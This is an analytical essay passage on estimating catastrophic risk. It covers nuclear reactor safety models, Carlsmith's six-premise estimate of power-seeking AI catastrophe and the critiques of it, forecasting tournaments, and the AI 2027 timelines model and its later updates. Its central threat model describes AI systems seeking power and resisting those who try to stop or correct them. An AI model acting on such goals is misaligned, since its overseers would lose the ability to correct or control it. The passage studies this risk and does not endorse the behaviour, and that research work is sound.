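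The study covered only American reactors of the early 1970s. American plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 22%, so the American record is also weak evidence about whether that rate was right.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, said in a 2015 lecture that the study's frequencies had proved "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. This is generous, because Rasmussen's team did not expect earthquakes, floods and other external events to add much to the risk. The Lewis review had listed tsunamis among the common causes that deserved attention. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that later plant risk assessments ignore damage from ageing, assume that the reactor vessel cannot fail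 and understate how often workers make mistakes.

### What regulators use the models for

Regulators have found the models most useful for locating weak points. Rasmussen's team estimated that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. The team also drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, though the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

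Analysts can also use a model to judge how serious a fault was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a plant whose staff discover that an emergency pump has been broken for six months. The analyst sets that pump's chance of working to zero and recalculates the risk. In the two-pump example, the chance that emergency cooling fails rises from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 100, so the risk during those months was about nine times the normal level. This ratio stays the same even if the estimated frequency of pipe breaks is ten times too low, because the error affects both risk figures equally. But the ratio depends on the estimate of common-cause failures. If the pumps were fully independent, the risk would have been 100 times the normal level.

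In 1990, the NRC published a study of five plants that used 15 more years of data and found the plants safer than WASH-1400 had estimated. In 1995, the agency called for greater use of probabilistic models in all regulatory matters, but as a complement to its fixed engineering requirements. Under those requirements, a plant must be able to withstand specified failures, such as a major break in the cooling system, and have several layers of protection, whatever total risk the model estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar combination in all five industries it examined and recommends it for AI.

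This approach depends on a lot of information. Engineers know how a reactor's parts connect because they designed it, and they can estimate how often each part fails from tests and from use elsewhere. Operators also report faults that are much less serious than a core melt. For a study published in 1982, analysts screened 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 events that could have been early steps towards severe core damage, 52 of them significant. They ranked Three Mile Island first and Browns Ferry second. These reports let analysts check parts of their models without waiting for another core melt. They help less with rare external events, because operators cannot test how high the largest wave will be in the way they can test a pump every month.

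## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Some researchers have applied the arithmetic of reactor safety studies to AI systems that might escape human control, although there are no failure records for these systems like those engineers have for pumps and valves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, as in an event tree, and multiplied them to get a probability of about 5% for catastrophe by this route by 2070.

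Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and a permanent loss of control might too.

### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system with a faulty objective would have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to stop it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard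 to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
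| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He doubts the second premise mainly because people might do the same work with collections of specialised tools that do not plan. On the third, he expects developers to find it hard to control a system's goals when they can only reward its behaviour. But they may have decades to work on the problem, and ordinary testing should expose many faults. He thinks smaller accidents would probably come before a trillion-dollar one and might prompt a response. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is also far short of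 the end of human control.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%, but the revised report gives no new numbers for the premises. Faster progress in AI cannot explain the change by itself, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. So he must have raised at least one of those four, or allowed more for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

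The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15 points gives 17%, and lowering each by 15 points gives 1%. Few people could say confidently whether the third premise's probability should be 40% or 55%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

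### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy invited people to review a draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers who let Carlsmith publish their comments. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Half gave 2% or less.

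The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of five reviewers: Thorstad, the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
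| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. He expects the technology to arrive later, thinks people could regain control fairly easily in most cases, and suspects that the values of uncorrected systems would be only slightly wrong. The two of them could therefore limit their discussion to those three points.

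Wallace and the software engineer agree on 2% for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but thinks serious damage would be almost certain if they did and the third premise held. The engineer expects them to be built and to be hard to make safe, but thinks early warnings would prevent serious damage. A breakthrough in AI planning should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer, which no one could tell from their totals alone.

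In 2023, under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate the probability of the same premises. Their overall probability of catastrophe was 1%. Their median answers to the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but that such systems were much less likely to cause a disaster. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far their record on shorter-term questions applied to one about 2070.

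### The multiple-stage objection

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argues that the method lowers the estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near one half. Multiplying n such probabilities gives roughly 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's six-step argument and the three-premise version in his appendix both gave 5%, which lies between those figures. Soares suspects that the number of steps strongly influenced the result.

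Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the mistake, if there is one, must be in the probabilities. One likely mistake is to treat later steps as if the earlier ones had taught us nothing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world each failure has a 90% chance, and in a careful world 10%. Before learning anything, an observer gives each failure a probability of 50%, and may be tempted to multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 to get 12.5%. But the first failure is a sign that the world is careless. The probability of the second should then be 82%, and that of the third 89%, so the correct total is

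0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36%.

Common-cause failures in reactors pose the same problem, but an engineer can look for a concrete shared cause, such as a maintenance crew. In Carlsmith's argument, the shared cause might be as vague as the competence of governments and companies, and it is hard to fully imagine what we would believe after seeing them fail several times.

The other likely mistake is to leave out routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, so he would apparently add much more.

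Soares also objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a series of conditions all holding, so survival needs only one of them to fail. He reverses this structure by supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful about safety. Someone might modestly assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly thinks that asking only how to avoid catastrophe leads people to underestimate the risk. He would also ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

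Carlsmith had foreseen much of this. He replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen. The chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. Shortening an argument can hide such conditions as easily as lengthening it can exaggerate them. He thinks an argument should be split at its natural divisions, and a factor that drives several steps should become its own premise. He did concede to Soares that he had been considering a higher number for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage may often be worlds in which humans lose control completely.

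Soares's preferred remedy can produce the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to an event and slightly overestimating the probability of each can make the event look too likely. If six independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 74%. At 10% each, it is 47%. An author who finds it hard to assign a probability below 10% will therefore reach a high total just by thinking of more routes.

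The objection is a good reason to suspect that Carlsmith's 5% is too low, but it doesn't show by how much. Soares tested himself by quickly estimating a probability for each of the six premises, and got 69%, compared with 77% from his three-step version. Splitting the argument into more steps lowered his answer only slightly, so it explains very little of the gap between him and Carlsmith. Most of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI and governments.

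### The charge that every step is speculative

Other critics think Carlsmith's numbers are far too high, or that nobody has grounds for giving any. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of one in a thousand. He wanted a stronger positive argument that systems with many different goals would seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that he thinks many of these proofs face. Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, was wary of relying on the idea that AI systems have "objectives", and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

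Carlsmith shares some of this unease. The argument seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he has a general sense that such visions of the future tend to be wrong. He also points out that he mostly discusses the subject with his friends and colleagues, who are unusually worried about it. He says he tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but there is no way to check how well he did.

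A lack of evidence is a better reason for a wide range of probabilities than for a tiny probability. Someone who thinks nobody can know how hard it will be to make these systems safe has no reason to give that premise 0.1% or 99%. To get an overall probability below one in a million, a critic has to give at least one of the six premises less than 10%, and should have a reason for doing so. Thorstad would probably answer that an extraordinary claim deserves a very low probability until someone has argued for it properly. That is a fair position, but it concerns where the burden of proof lies, which adjusting the six numbers can't settle.

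The premises are also vague, so two people may give different numbers because they have different events in mind. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises but divides the argument slightly differently. For example, it includes the condition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training.

### Sliders and simulations

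The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project aimed to show which assumptions lead people to different conclusions about AI risk. As part of it, Martin, Chrisman and Englander put Carlsmith's argument into software in 2023. Users set a slider for each premise and compare their overall estimate with those of the reviewers. They can then decide how much weight to give the six-step argument relative to broader comparisons, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe or revolutionary technology came true.

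Sliders deal with parameter uncertainty, but most of the complaints at a workshop on the model were about its form. Participants found that the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, did not fit several of the takeovers they could imagine. For example, an AI system might gain power quietly and legally because people keep handing it more responsibility, with no disaster beforehand. The third premise also covers very different worlds, including some where careful developers have safe systems that could help contain the dangerous ones and others where nobody has such systems. A user has to average over all these worlds to choose a single number for each later premise.

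In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow (2022), a pseudonymous health economist, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk with questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, then used Monte Carlo simulation to study the spread of opinion. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, Froolow picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers. Treating the survey's central answers as exact gives a risk of 18.7%, but about half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%. Froolow found a similar pattern using numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

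To see where the difference comes from, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of the experts put the probability at 10% and half at 90%.

| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four results is 25%, the same as the product of the average answers, 50% and 50%, but the median is only 9%. The product is high only when every answer is high, so most combinations give a low result, and a few very high ones raise the mean above the median.

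If the four combinations are equally credible, the probability of catastrophe is 25%, and decisions about how much prevention is worth should use that figure. Martin, Chrisman and Englander make the same point. As they widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's inputs, the median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. If the argument is rewritten so that survival needs every step, more uncertainty makes catastrophe seem more likely instead. In both cases, being less sure of the inputs does not change the actual risk.

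Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, rather than the mean or median forecast. Very low forecasts reduce this figure sharply. For two forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but this method gives about 9%. One reader of the essay thought the method was a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, while another asked what it could mean as an average over possible worlds.

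Drawing each answer separately causes a further problem, because it breaks up the views that people actually hold. Nine of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave a usable number for all six premises. The average of their nine products is 11%. If we average their answers to each premise first and then multiply, as if the answers were unrelated, we get about 6%. The difference arises because reviewers who gave high numbers for one premise tended to give high numbers for others. (The median of the nine products is 3.5%.)

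Froolow's approach is better suited to choosing what to study. The most useful difference between the low-risk and high-risk simulated forecasts was whether people could contain a misaligned system that already had some resources. Froolow therefore recommended more research on containment and less on the overall probability.

### Newer models

Later work has mostly kept Carlsmith's method and changed the steps. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable the harmful ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 16, or about 6%.

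Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, compares this to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm occurs only when the holes in every layer line up. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how well each layer works should assign catastrophe a higher probability than first appears, because of how the layers are related. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty and treats the limits of such "linear" models as a philosophical problem. Soares's objection also applies to the Swiss cheese model, since it multiplies the probabilities of a series of failures.

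An alternative is to list complete futures and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* gives an example from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which the probabilities of AI catastrophes by 2100 add up to about 25%. Only 14 percentage points come from AI systems escaping control. Most of the rest comes from people using AI to seize power, or mistreating animals or digital minds on a vast scale, and Carlsmith left out both. Adding up scenarios makes such omissions easier to notice, but it doesn't require the forecaster to explain how any scenario would come about.

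### Using the six numbers

Carlsmith wrote that he hoped to make disagreement more productive, and that promoting a specific number was not his main aim. The model succeeded by that standard, because it showed that Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith differed on three premises and that the superforecasters' doubts were about what happens after dangerous systems exist. It also lets readers check their beliefs for consistency, since anyone who thinks catastrophe by this route is more likely than not must give each of the six premises a probability above 50%.

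The model is much less useful for estimating the total risk. The 5% depends on judgements that Carlsmith changed with his mood and revised upwards more than a year later, and other informed people's totals differed from one another by a factor of millions. Anyone who quotes the 5% should at least include the six inputs, so that others can replace those that are out of date.

The first premise's probability is the easiest to update. A reader who now regards the premise as settled can set it to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's total to 7.9% if nothing else changes. The fifth is much harder to update, because reviewers' estimates for it ranged from below 1% to 95%, and evidence that AI has become more capable does not by itself show whether people could regain control of it after a serious failure.

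## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, so nobody can score it yet. But some people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have also made short-term predictions about AI progress, and many of those can now be checked. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very fast progress, and actual progress has since been slower than the scenario in some ways and faster in others.

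### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. Superforecasters and experts started in separate teams, which the institute later mixed. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

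The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the main results. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives median estimates, and the experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
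| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A forecasting tournament normally pays people for accuracy once the answers are known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. Three months before this tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter. Debate did not make up for the slow feedback. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

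The institute later brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find out what would change their minds. The concerned participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their disagreement about this century was therefore partly about timing.

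### Scoring the short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
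| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all four, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The three damaged reactors at Fukushima raised the same problem.

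The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts lost their advantage partly because they expected more progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

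Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

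The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their views about long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because the participants' scores were close together and only a few of the questions concerned AI. The result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, but it does not show that the two estimates are equally good.

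### How a task length becomes a date

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and become far more capable than people. It has two endings, one in which companies and governments race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AI to match people in all areas. Their median dates were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late years.

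The dates drew on a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) that predicts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task the leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR timed skilled people on tasks that took them from one second to several hours, which put very different tests on a single scale. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The model needs these inputs:

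- **Current horizon:** 15 minutes in March 2025.
- **Required horizon:** Lifland chose 10 years of work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose six weeks.
- **Doubling time:** 4.5 months. METR had found about seven months for 2019–2025, but 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, on few data points.
- **Shape of the trend:** Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more.
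- **Adjustments:** about four extra months to make the system cheap and fast enough, and about one month less because companies have better models than they release.

The program varies most of these inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

This cannot exceed 45 months, however large n is. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to various lengths, before any adjustments.

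| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. If the doubling time is constant, raising the requirement from six weeks to 1,000 years delays the forecast date by almost five years. If doublings get shorter, the same change delays it by only one year. The forecast date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

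The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so growth is faster than exponential even in the case labelled "exponential". The second method estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds time for further obstacles such as working without automatic feedback. The time-horizon method gave a median of 2027 with either Lifland's or Jurkovic's inputs. Neither forecaster fully trusted it, and their overall medians were 2030 and 2028 respectively.

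### The critique and the reply

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The strongest objection was to the curve with shrinking doubling times, which reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months from any starting point. When a Reddit user changed the current horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also treated the 10% reduction in each doubling time as exact, despite its importance.

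METR had only 11 data points, which many curves fit. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell them apart on past data. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months. Six defensible curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Economists have the same problem with climate damage functions, which agree at 2°C and differ enormously at 6°C.

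There were plainer mistakes too. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on the research-engineering tasks, but their program used a date supplied by each forecaster instead. The scenario's publicly shared graph did not come from the model.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several of these points, but not the main one. They argued that many things that matter to the date have no data behind them, and that leaving them out is no more neutral than guessing. They thought longer tasks might require few new skills, so going from 100 years to 1,000 could be easier than going from one day to ten. titotal replied that on their curve the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could change so much in that time.

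titotal is right that the model provides little independent evidence for its dates, since the choice of curve does most of the work. But Lifland and Kokotajlo are also right that a constant doubling time is a choice. They estimated that someone who rejected the shrinking doubling times but kept their other assumptions would still give a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a chance of more than 10%. One reader in the discussion suggested treating the model as a check that the story did not obviously contradict known trends, rather than as the source of the story. That seems the fairest use of it. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal that defends using such models, reports that its author had already set the chance of shrinking doubling times to about zero.

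Lifland's revised version treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the two methods' medians to 2029 and 2030. In December 2025 the team disclosed an error in the part of the program that calculates how much AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, for instance, progress should have been 1.87 times its normal speed, but the program made it 3.06 times. The error alone had made the median about nine months too early. The team also added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement.

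### The record for 2025

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so it is easier to check than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
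| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-matching run of the original model, so the model was almost exactly right on this measure. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the forecast's best-known graph, which was mistaken. Anyone judging by that graph would have thought progress was well behind the forecast.

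The average pace also hides a large miss. The scenario's acceleration depends on how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, scored this speed-up at only 17% of what it had predicted. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. A defender of the scenario pointed out in reply that revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project explains that it started from too high a figure, having written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

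Many of the looser predictions held up. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) notes that coding agents advanced enormously while agents for shoppers sold poorly, much as the scenario had described. Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual top score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

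### 2026

The group replaced its model at the end of 2025 and began forecasting an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Within a few months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because time horizons were doubling faster than expected and companies had widely adopted coding agents.

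In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The new method tracks how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that this speedup was 2, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that automation would arrive at a speedup of 20. With these guesses, the speedup minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automation in about May 2028.

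The method still depends on a doubtful starting figure for the speed-up. A speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, gives a date of about May 2029, while 4, the average in a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic, gives about September 2027. But no starting figure makes the curve go to infinity.

The same update estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed some predictions for mid-2026 that had proved wrong. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure against intruders than predicted.

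In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to its data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on the company's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario.

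Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

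To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure. Those runs gave a median of February 2027, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This method is reasonable if the model has the right form and only its numbers are wrong. But the model had given less than a 4% chance to what happened, so its form may be wrong, and the matching runs are the ones with the most extreme inputs. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

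METR's headline figure is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept anything from 1.3 to 3 times for the overall acceleration. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but accepted that the cuts made them harder for others to check.

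The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The scenario's main date, early 2027 for a superhuman coder, has not yet come. METR found that, as of October, AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers and did little research entirely on its own.

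### From the speed of AI to the risk of catastrophe

A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress supports only part of an estimate of catastrophe. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave a combined 42% to his first three premises, about whether people will build dangerous systems, but only 0.5% to the last three, about whether such systems would cause an irreversible disaster. If a reader concludes that superforecasters underestimate AI and treats the first three premises as certain, the product of all six rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. Getting near the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in the tournament would require higher probabilities for the last three premises, and mathematics medals and revenue figures don't test those.

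The same limit applies to *AI 2027*. Its two endings share the same story until late 2027, so everything that has happened up to December 2026 fits both equally well. Someone impressed by its predictions about coding has reason to take its forecast for the next few months seriously, but hardly any more reason than before to believe its account of what AI systems do once people can no longer control them.

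The speed of AI progress matters to anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on having plenty of time. A sceptic who expected powerful AI in the 2080s and thought governments would have learned to manage it by then should now be more worried about this century. A sceptic who thought people would easily keep control of it whenever it arrived has much less reason to be more worried.

The record of past forecasts has not brought agreement even about the speed of AI progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published three weeks after METR's report, records a debate in which Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Forecasters also cannot simply correct for past bias, because the scenario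 predicted too much progress for 2025 and its authors' model then predicted too little for 2026. A plan for AI that works only if Kokotajlo is right, or only if Erdil is, requires more accuracy than either kind of forecast has shown.

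## From a disputed probability of AI catastrophe to a decision

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and whether to restrict the companies that build the most capable systems, while experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. An economist has calculated what a government should spend if it accepts a given estimate. Two computer scientists think governments should not base policy on such estimates.

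### What a 1% risk is worth

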